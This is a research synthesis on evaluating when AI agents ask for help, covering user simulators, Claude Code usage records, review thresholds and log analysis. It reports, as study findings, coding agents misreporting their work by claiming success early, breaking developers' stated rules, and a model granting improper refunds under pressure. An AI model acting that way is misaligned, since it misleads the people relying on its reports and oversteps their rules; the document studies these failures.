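Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with AAVE speakers. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. In the other three countries, where all participants were aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indians (calibration error 18.9 points), 43.5% with Kenyans (15.6 points) and 43.7% with Nigerians (17.6 points). Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Small differences in calibration error mean little, because a group of 40 produced only about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty, and with so few, even a perfect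 simulator would show an error of roughly 5 points by chance.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. In the conversations with people, they blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures and the agent alone for 24%. With simulated users, the figures were 40% and 49%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore see too many execution errors and too few misunderstandings. However, some of the human errors may come from the experiment, because participants worked from a script, and misreading a script is different from describing one's own needs badly.

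The 9-point difference between simulators that Caban cites comes from this study. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, twice as often as people did. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but increased it for the other two groups. Giving it an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

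Seshadri and colleagues note that they tested one agent on one kind of task, only in English, and compared age groups only in the United States. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with 451 people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with real people, but the researchers attribute this to the models following instructions poorly rather than to realism.

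### What simulated users leave out

Even a free simulator usually leaves out several things that make asking for help harder at work.

- **Delay.** A simulated user normally replies at once, so the agent never has to choose between waiting for an answer and getting on with something else.
- **Impatience.** When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, a person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another request. Seshadri and colleagues cite *Impatient users confuse AI agents* (He and colleagues, 2025), which simulates human traits to test agents.
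- **Mistaken answers.** People misread and misremember things. Simulators make errors too, but often of a different kind: in one of Jain and Sandhu's runs, the simulated customer claimed to be turning off a phone's airplane mode without doing so.
- **Changes of mind.** *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* tests these deliberately. A simulated user can also abandon a requirement by accident. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, describe one that accepted an ordinary HD image although its instructions, like the real user's messages, specified 8K.
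- **The cost of interruption.** A simulated user has no other work to interrupt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked people whether the agent's questions were too many and how much effort they took to answer. That measures part of the burden, but people paid to sit through a conversation aren't being pulled away from anything else.

Better instructions don't easily fix these problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed even less emotion than before. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. On the full set of tasks, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

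### Checking a simulator against people

Researchers sometimes try a second simulator to see whether their results hold. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), a study of hospital referrals, found similar trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek playing the patient, and cited this as confirmation that its evaluation was reliable. The similarity shows that the results are stable across the two models, but both could share a fault, such as describing symptoms too clearly. The study's comparison with three physicians playing patients is more relevant, although physicians also describe symptoms better than most patients.

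Measures of realism can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, dropping requirements or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of them, and all three missed the favouritism. The researchers designed their own measures in response to these gaps, so it is less impressive that these detected all ten. Their measures were much better at detecting a fault across many conversations than at telling whether a particular conversation was faulty.

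A more practical test of a simulator is whether work done with it benefits real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. Training against a model told to play a user produced no detectable improvement, and people preferred the trained assistant 51% of the time. They preferred it 58% of the time when the simulator was built from real users' messages. The experiment concerns training, but it suggests that a plausible role-play can be a poor substitute for real users.

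### Can an inaccurate simulator still rank agents?

Like a benchmark, a simulator that gives inaccurate success rates can still rank agents correctly if it distorts every agent's score equally. Developers who want to know whether a new version beats the old one may need only the ranking, and a simulator lets them repeat the comparison cheaply.

To test this defence, researchers would have to run several agents on the same tasks with both the simulator and people. They would also need a second group of people, to measure how closely human rankings agree. Neither *Lost in Simulation* nor Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study can provide this evidence, because each gave people only one agent.

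Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents with each of six simulators and compared the results with a ranking based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent. The simulator that best matched the real-session ranking used a method from *SimulatorArena* (2025). Its Kendall correlation was 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and ranking combined, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, had a correlation of 0.44, or about 26 pairs. Around 6% of random orderings would do at least as well. The real-session ranking has weaknesses too, since it relies on satisfaction that Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred from users' messages, and users can be satisfied with incorrect work.

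Evidence from other fields is encouraging but indirect. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional support, two simulators' rankings of models correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. However, each simulator gave its own model a higher score than the other simulator did, and uneven errors like this can change a ranking. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve search systems and compared the result with a ranking based on expert judgements of which documents were relevant. The correlation was 0.66 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.90), and it reached 0.91 on two newer collections. Because the comparison was with expert judgements, it doesn't show agreement with people using the systems.

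Simulated users can also help weak agents more than strong ones. In one example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a user wants a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both images and another delivered only prompts for making them elsewhere, but the same simulated user called both results "perfect". In another example, the simulated user found a programming error and told the agent how to fix it, whereas the real user had only complained that the program wasn't updating. This would help an agent that can't find its own bugs more than one that can.

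The same problem arises with help-seeking, because a simulator that answers vague questions in full helps the agents that ask them. None of these ranking comparisons measured how well agents asked for help, so the defence remains untested for that ability. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds.

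## What do records of deployed agents show?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from people using agents for their own work. One contains 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The other comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish.

The figures on questions and interruptions come from about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic counts by turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the sessions, so they had Claude classify them.

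### How often does Claude Code ask?

As goals became more complex, Claude asked for clarification more often and people interrupted it more often, but Claude's questions increased faster. Accounts of this result use "twice as often" for two different comparisons. Anthropic writes that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), by the software company Cosmic AI, instead compares Claude with people, reporting that on the most complex goals Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

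Anthropic's text doesn't state those two percentages, so they are less certain than the trend. Both comparisons can still be true. If 16.4% is right, Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) repeats the finding that Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while people interrupt only slightly more.

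Claude also sorted the reasons for 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or details for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
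| To clear up a request that was vague or incomplete | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some people who supplied missing context were probably providing information Claude should have asked for. Others were correcting mistakes that no question would have prevented, and the categories don't separate the two.

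### Does asking more often show good judgement?

Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that the rate may be affected by product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts.

The records aren't enough to settle the matter because they don't include the questions Claude should have asked but didn't. In this invented example, every question is about information that is actually missing.

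| | Simplest tasks | Most complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a gap | 10% | 40% |
| Turns in which the agent asks | 7% | 16% |
| Share of those gaps it asks about | 70% | 40% |

The agent asks more than twice as often on complex tasks, but it also misses 24 gaps per 100 turns, compared with 3 on simpler tasks. A usage record shows only how often the agent asked, not how many gaps there were. HiL-Bench plants the gaps in its tasks, so their number is known.

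Records of deployed agents also don't show what would have happened if Claude had asked instead of guessing, or the reverse. If Claude offers two approaches and the user picks one, Claude might have picked the same one without asking, in which case the question only interrupted the user. If Claude guesses and the user accepts the result, the user might still have preferred something else if asked.

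### Traces of questions that agents didn't ask

When an agent doesn't ask a question it should have asked, the record sometimes shows this because the user objects to the result. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied records of 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and to give each episode one or more labels.

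- In 27% of episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of these, the request had left an important gap, and the agent filled it with a plausible guess. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.
- In 12%, the agent misdiagnosed the technical problem. The most common cause was acting before it had looked at enough of the project, which is a failure of information selection.
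- In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.
- In 38%, it broke a rule that the developer had stated. Few questions would have helped here, and in some cases the rule was to stop asking for confirmation.

Multiplying the two figures in the first item gives about 12% of all episodes, or 1,900 cases in which a question might have prevented the trouble. That number is rough because the causes were hard to label. In a sample, GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed labels 72% of the time, and two experts matched each other only 65% of the time. The count also excludes developers who fixed the code themselves without saying so, so it doesn't show how often a needed question went unasked.

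Public records also conflict with Anthropic's finding that Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. An earlier, smaller release of the dataset supplied about a quarter of Tang, Chen and colleagues' sessions, so the two studies overlap.

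Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising but don't explain it. The developers they studied are early adopters, their average mixes simple and complex work, and the two teams may have defined a request for clarification differently. The claim that Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it holds only for Anthropic's own data until someone applies the same definition to both sets of records.

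Interruptions are also a low baseline for comparison because they leave out most pushback. Users in these sessions pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, nearly always by correcting the agent after it had finished.

### Can agents ask often and still ask too little?

On HiL-Bench and similar tests, agents often fail to ask for information they need. They can still ask questions at a high rate in use, partly because that rate is measured per turn and the tests are measured per task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. If Claude asked a question in 16.4% of them, it would average 0.66 questions per session, whereas a HiL-Bench task requires answers to three to five.

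People at work also fill gaps in their requests without being asked, by looking at the result and sending another message. No benchmark with a silent user allows this. Many ordinary requests may also have no gap that matters, so agents could be right to ask few questions about them. Benchmarks measure what agents do when requests are known to have gaps, and usage records count agents' questions without showing how many gaps there were. Neither measures the share of tasks at work that have gaps, which is *q* in the earlier formula for success in use.

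### People adapt to the agent

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

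Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, in which new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave early. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

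The same mistake can therefore have different consequences. If an agent tries to delete the wrong folder, a new user sees a request for approval and can refuse it, but an experienced user with automatic approval has to notice in time to stop it.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The product and people's habits could both have changed over those months, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the agent.

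### What the user brings

Anthropic's expertise study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Claude rated each user's expertise at the specific task, so a senior engineer new to a programming language could count as a beginner.

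| | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after the session hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success means Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Each prompt from an expert also led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

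It is hard to tell from the table whether expertise leads to success, because Claude rated both from the same transcript. One signal of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert. Anthropic's adjustments don't remove that problem.

Another signal was how precisely users gave directions. If experts do write more complete requests, they leave the agent fewer gaps to fill, so *q* depends on the user as well as the workplace. A fixed-task score would then predict an expert's results with an agent better than a novice's.

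### Beliefs carry over between tasks

What people delegate also depends on how accurate they think the AI is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 240 people, who each made 30 decisions. They worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed for each type of task. For each decision, they could accept the AI's output or act independently.

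The researchers compared people's changing beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Suppose someone starts out as confident as if they had seen the AI succeed in six cases out of ten. After one more success, Bayes' rule gives seven out of eleven, so the belief should rise from 60% to 63.6%. People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would be to 61.8%.

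People also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 points higher after one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though its accuracy had changed. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational response. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task may well be better than average at another.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy most influenced whether they delegated to it. The evidence on self-confidence is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that self-confident people relied on the AI less even when their beliefs about its accuracy were held constant, but the introduction reports no such effect.

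The experiment had people accept or reject scripted outputs, so it doesn't show how people supervise a working agent. If the same habits apply, someone who has watched an agent handle routine code for months may trust it too much with a database, and someone who saw an early version fail may keep checking a much better one.

### Agents that stop by design

Outside coding assistants, developers often decide in advance when a person will step in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

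Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the first threshold as fewer than ten.) In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams used workflows with a preset sequence of tasks. Designers of such systems make many of the decisions about when to involve a person, so a model's poor judgement about when to ask for help may do less damage than in an open-ended agent.

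Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The other five built their own benchmarks. Teams explained that regulated fields have little public data and that each client's tools and procedures differ. In the survey, 74% of the 31 respondents used human checks to evaluate their agents.

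Some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents, which is a practical reason not to choose a model by its public score. But Pan and colleagues didn't compare benchmark scores with results, so the 75% figure doesn't show how well the scores predict results.

The researchers found their first interviewees through their professional network and expanded from there. They recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley summit and online course, a meetup and social media. Companies also chose whether to take part. The percentages describe teams that had deployed systems and were interested in sharing what they had learnt, at a time when they were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3.

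### What counts as success in a usage record?

A benchmark has an answer key, but with usage records someone has to infer whether the work succeeded, and the result depends heavily on the standard used. Among sessions with reasonably expert users, about 30% succeeded under Anthropic's strict measure and more than 90% under its loosest. A session can go well without leaving firm evidence of success. Maintainers in METR's study rejected half of the patches that had passed tests, so passing tests is weak evidence that code is acceptable.

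A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied at 50 or more out of 100, but only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits. The average rating was 73.2. The researchers calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and never recorded, and each deserved a zero.

Users also choose which tasks to give an agent, so its success rate can fall even as it improves. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If users give it four easy tasks for every hard one, its success rate is 82%. A better version succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 65% of hard ones, but users now trust it with as many hard tasks as easy ones, so the rate drops to 80%. Something like this may be happening with Claude Code, since Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27% over seven months.

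Anthropic has a commercial interest in what it reports about Claude, and it uses Claude to classify the evidence. In one check of the records from customers' agents, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when they did not. Anthropic's estimate that a person was involved in 73% of these agents' actions is therefore an upper limit.

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let a few outside groups, including METR, design their own studies of its usage data. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the researchers' questions about each one, so even these studies depend on Claude's interpretation of what happened.

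## How could evaluations measure these decisions?

An evaluation built from a random sample of real cases can measure both how common gaps are and how many of them an agent misses. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate this for an agent that processes invoices.

### Two agents and 200 invoices

The agent reads a supplier's invoice, matches it to a purchase order, and approves it for payment or returns it to a clerk. A company draws 200 invoices at random from the past three months. Two clerks read the emails and corrections that followed each one, and note any information the agent would have needed that wasn't in the files when the invoice arrived. They find that nothing was missing for 160 invoices and that one piece of information was missing for each of the other 40. In one of the 40, a supplier billed $4,200 for a $3,900 order, and only the buyer knows whether she agreed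 to the increase.

Agents F and H each process all 200 invoices under three conditions:

- with full information, because the clerks have added every missing fact to the files
- without help, so the gaps remain and nobody answers questions
- with help at a price, where the agent can question the buyer, and each question takes $2 of her time

A silent error is an invoice that the agent gets wrong without warning anyone. A needless question is one that doesn't fill a gap.

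| | Agent F | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with full information | 190 | 180 |
| Correct without help | 164 | 148 |
| Silent errors without help | 36 | 24 |
| Correct with help | 170 | 175 |
| Silent errors with help | 30 | 15 |
| Handed back to a clerk with help | 0 | 10 |
| Missed gaps, out of 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Useful questions | 10 | 32 |
| Needless questions | 6 | 48 |

Each invoice the agent handles correctly saves the company $5 of a clerk's time, and each one it hands back saves nothing. A silent error costs $5 to correct if a second clerk checks every payment before it goes out, and costs the company $20 if payments go out automatically. With help available, the net values are as follows.

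| | Agent F | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| A silent error costs $5 | $668 | $640 |
| A silent error costs $20 | $218 | $415 |

F is the better choice when somebody checks the payments, and H is better when nobody does. The better choice changes when an error costs about $6.90. Ask-F1, HiL-Bench's score for asking, is 0.36 for F and 0.53 for H in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this change.

For simplicity, the example assumes both agents behave the same way at both settings. A real evaluation should state the penalties in the instructions and run the agents again for each setting, because a good agent would ask more questions when errors carry a larger penalty.

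### What each comparison isolates

The full-information run is an ordinary fixed-task test, and it shows that F is better at processing invoices when nothing is missing. Removing some of the facts lowers F's result by 26 invoices and H's by 32. Without help, H handed back 28 invoices, while F guessed every time and made 36 silent errors, so H's larger loss doesn't mean it has worse judgement.

The difference between runs with and without help measures the benefit of asking. With help, F recovers 6 of the 26 invoices it had lost, and H recovers 27 of 32. But H also asks many needless questions, so being able to ask adds only $20 to its net value when an error costs $5, compared with $155 when an error costs $20.

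Needless questions are easiest to see on the 160 complete invoices, which have no counterpart in HiL-Bench.

These runs don't fully separate searching from asking. The buyer's approval might be in an old email that the agent could have found, and the clerks should then count a question about it as needless. A yoked run, in which H works from the documents F chose and F works from the documents H chose, would show whether an agent picked the wrong documents or misread the right ones. The company could also record each agent's confidence before it approves a payment and draw a risk-coverage curve to decide how many doubtful cases the agent should hand back.

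### Why keep the complete invoices?

Testing 100 complete invoices and 100 with gaps would change the ranking. A company might choose this split if it mainly wants to learn about gaps, since testing complete invoices is expensive. The table gives the net value per invoice when an error costs $5, assuming that all needless questions were about complete invoices.

| | Agent F | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
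| Complete invoice | $4.43 | $3.65 |
| Invoice with a gap | −$1.00 | $1.40 |
| Average if 20% have gaps | $3.34 | $3.20 |
| Average if 50% have gaps | $1.71 | $2.53 |

H scores higher on the half-and-half set, even though F is worth more to this company. The company can still test extra invoices with gaps if it corrects for them afterwards by counting each complete invoice 1.6 times and each one with a gap 0.4 times. This restores the averages of $3.34 and $3.20. But the company needs a random sample of its work to find out how common gaps are before it can calculate those weights.

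This applies Brunswik's representative design to invoices. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) similarly want tests for government work to match the real mix of tasks, partly because officials spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions that need discretion and much more on administration and coordination. They used a language model to help check 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks against six criteria, and no benchmark met all six. The biggest shortfalls were in relevance to the public sector and in reporting measures such as cost and fairness, so the result doesn't show how many benchmarks have an unrealistic mix of tasks.

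### Checking the score against later results

Even a careful evaluation on past invoices only predicts performance on new ones. To test the predictions, the company could record them, then randomly assign new invoices to F and H for three months. It would count corrections and questions to buyers, and measure clerks' time. It would also have to recheck a random sample of approved payments, because the other measures would miss errors that nobody had noticed.

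That would show whether the company chose the right agent. Testing the evaluation method itself would require more agents, perhaps several dozen. Researchers would rank them by full-information score and by net value with help, then see which ranking better matches the agents' results at work. If the full-information score predicts those results just as well, the extra conditions aren't worth paying for.

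Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose something related. They would rank agents by "predictive validity" instead of average score, but they use the term for the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark's own tasks and their ranks on different tasks. Results at work don't enter into it. They suggest three ways of choosing the different tasks, from the mildest change to the strongest:

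1. Hold back a random part of the benchmark.
2. Rank agents on some kinds of equipment and test them on another. An agent chosen for its work on chillers would have to do well on hydraulic pumps.
3. Reword the tasks, rename the equipment, express dates differently or add irrelevant details, without changing the right answer.

A correlation describes a whole ranking and can't be used to rank one agent above another. Patel and colleagues therefore give each agent its own score, equal to its average result minus penalties for unstable ranks and uneven results across tasks. They have not decided how large the penalties should be.

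They do say what would count against them. They will publish their position as refuted if a controlled experiment fails to meet these conditions:

- The correlation between old and new ranks is below 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of change.
- Agents in the original top three drop out of the top five in at least 10% of random splits.
- Agents with higher averages tend to have less stable results, with a correlation above 0.2.
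- The new score produces a different top ten, with an overlap below 0.85.

Stating conditions in advance is good practice, but the last condition is very easy to meet. The overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so replacing one agent in a list of ten gives 9/11, or 0.82.

Most of the existing evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. Public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track. The execution correlation has a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, and so many ties make any ranking unreliable.

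Patel and colleagues have not run the experiment they propose. All their evidence concerns industrial maintenance, and much of it comes from 14 unpublished reports on extensions of the same benchmark. They have no data linking their rankings to results in use, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises. None of the three kinds of change tests help-seeking.

### How much human review does an agent need?

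In the invoice example, errors have a price, and the best agent is the one with the highest net value. A hospital or a bank may prefer to set a minimum success rate and find the cheapest way to reach it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment).

1. Run the agent on representative cases and score the results by the organisation's own definition of success.
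2. Use half the cases to choose a confidence threshold. The organisation accepts work above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. The aim is to find the threshold that needs the least review while still meeting the target.
3. Fix the threshold and test it on the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is at or above the target.

If the organisation accepts a share *c* of the cases without review, the success rate of the agent and the reviewers together is

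*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *a* is the agent's success rate on the accepted cases and *h* is the reviewers' success rate on the others.

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 750 clinical audits, 375 in each half. In one type of case, the agent has to work out from medical records whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time and set a target of 76%. The table shows seven of the 16 systems.

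| System | Correct alone | Sent to a person | Success with review | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |

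GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 score equally well on a leaderboard, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review and still had a lower success rate after it. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60. By the formula, Claude Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases it kept, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

Chatrath and colleagues picked this pair because the two systems had similar accuracy and different AUROCs, so the size of the difference isn't typical. A single target can also be misleading. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen had the better AUROC, but Qwen needed nearly twice as much review. Models' stated confidence tends to take only a few values, so the nearest usable threshold for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was so coarse that it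 met the target only by sending every case to a person.

The 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption, and some results depend heavily on it. GPT-5.6 Luna would no longer qualify if reviewers were right less than 89% of the time, whereas GPT-5.5 would qualify even at 67%. Reviewers also receive the cases the agent found doubtful, which may be harder than average for people too.

A target of 76% is modest, because the best systems were right 75.7% of the time without any review. At a target of 85%, every system needed a person to check more than 90% of its work. The study's design made this almost inevitable, because Chatrath and colleagues allowed for chance by choosing thresholds that beat the target by five points on the first half of the cases. A target of 85% therefore required 90% on those cases, which is the most the reviewers could achieve by themselves.

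The case study also tested review only after the agent had finished. The researchers could therefore compare thresholds without rerunning the agent, by applying each one to the same saved runs. A question in the middle of a task can change what the agent does afterwards, so testing each rule about when to ask would require new runs. READY allows for such rules in principle, but Chatrath and colleagues leave testing them to later work.

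### What do logs add?

Agent F made 30 silent errors, and the score doesn't show why. The agent may never have compared the invoice with the purchase order, or it may have noticed the extra $300 and approved it anyway. The log often shows which happened, because it records everything the agent received, did and submitted. It can also show that the agent made a correct approval without checking anything.

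*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing a precise question before reading the logs, making sure the logs contain enough to answer it, checking automatic labels against human ones, and then comparing how often the labelled behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. The paper tries this on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with 13 models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

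The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than worse ones. They then used two language models to check the logs of failed runs for errors in the benchmark, and reviewed every task themselves. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

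Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had underestimated performance by nearly 50%, since 20.8 is 48% less than 40.0. But they removed the flawed tasks instead of repairing and rerunning them. The two averages imply that agents completed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks on all five attempts, so removing these tasks, which were half of the total, was bound to nearly double the score. The agents might score above or below 40% on repaired versions.

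The list of flawed tasks is fairly reliable, though. Researchers at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of those are also on the list. But the automatic search looked only at failed runs, so it would miss a task that an agent can pass without doing the work.

The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar success rates. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, but an airline choosing between two current ones would want the same comparison.

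### From a score to a decision

The company with the invoices still has to decide what its results justify. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue that organisations often treat having a test result as evidence of safety, even when the test measured something else. All three work at Microsoft and base their argument on their experience of evaluating AI products, not on a systematic study.

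They describe six problems: identifying the harms a particular product could cause, testing it under suitable conditions, interpreting the numbers, checking what happened, applying results from one version to another, and knowing when the evidence is sufficient for a decision. Two of these apply to the invoice example. An agent's message that it has paid a supplier doesn't prove that any money moved, so the company should check its ledger. A test designed to find failures can show that failures are possible, but not how often they occur. One confirmed payment to a fraudster may be enough reason to change the agent's permissions, but choosing between F and H requires rates from matched runs on a representative sample.

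Palia and colleagues propose a written record that links one decision to one version of a product and one claim about it. The record covers how the test worked, what the evidence supports, what remains unknown and who accepts the remaining risk. For agent H, the record might state that the evaluation supports letting H approve invoices from existing suppliers when an error costs $20, but that the sample provides little evidence about new suppliers. It would also require the company to repeat the test if it changes the model or the approval rules.

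This would help the company avoid claiming too much, but Palia and colleagues acknowledge that filling in a form can't make a poor test valid. They also say the record should remain a proposal until studies show that it changes people's claims, tests or decisions.

### What realistic evaluation costs

Real cases contain private information. An invoice has bank details, prices and names, and removing them can also remove the clue that would have prompted an agent to ask. Palia and colleagues list alternatives, including consent, anonymised records, secure rooms for analysis and synthetic data, but warn that these can lose the context that made the cases realistic. AlphaEval used anonymised data, SWE-chat relied on consent, and Anthropic's pilot gave outside groups only Claude's answers about conversations. Chatrath and colleagues designed READY so a company can keep its cases private and publish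 only its claim. Their trial used an existing medical benchmark, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would trust such a claim.

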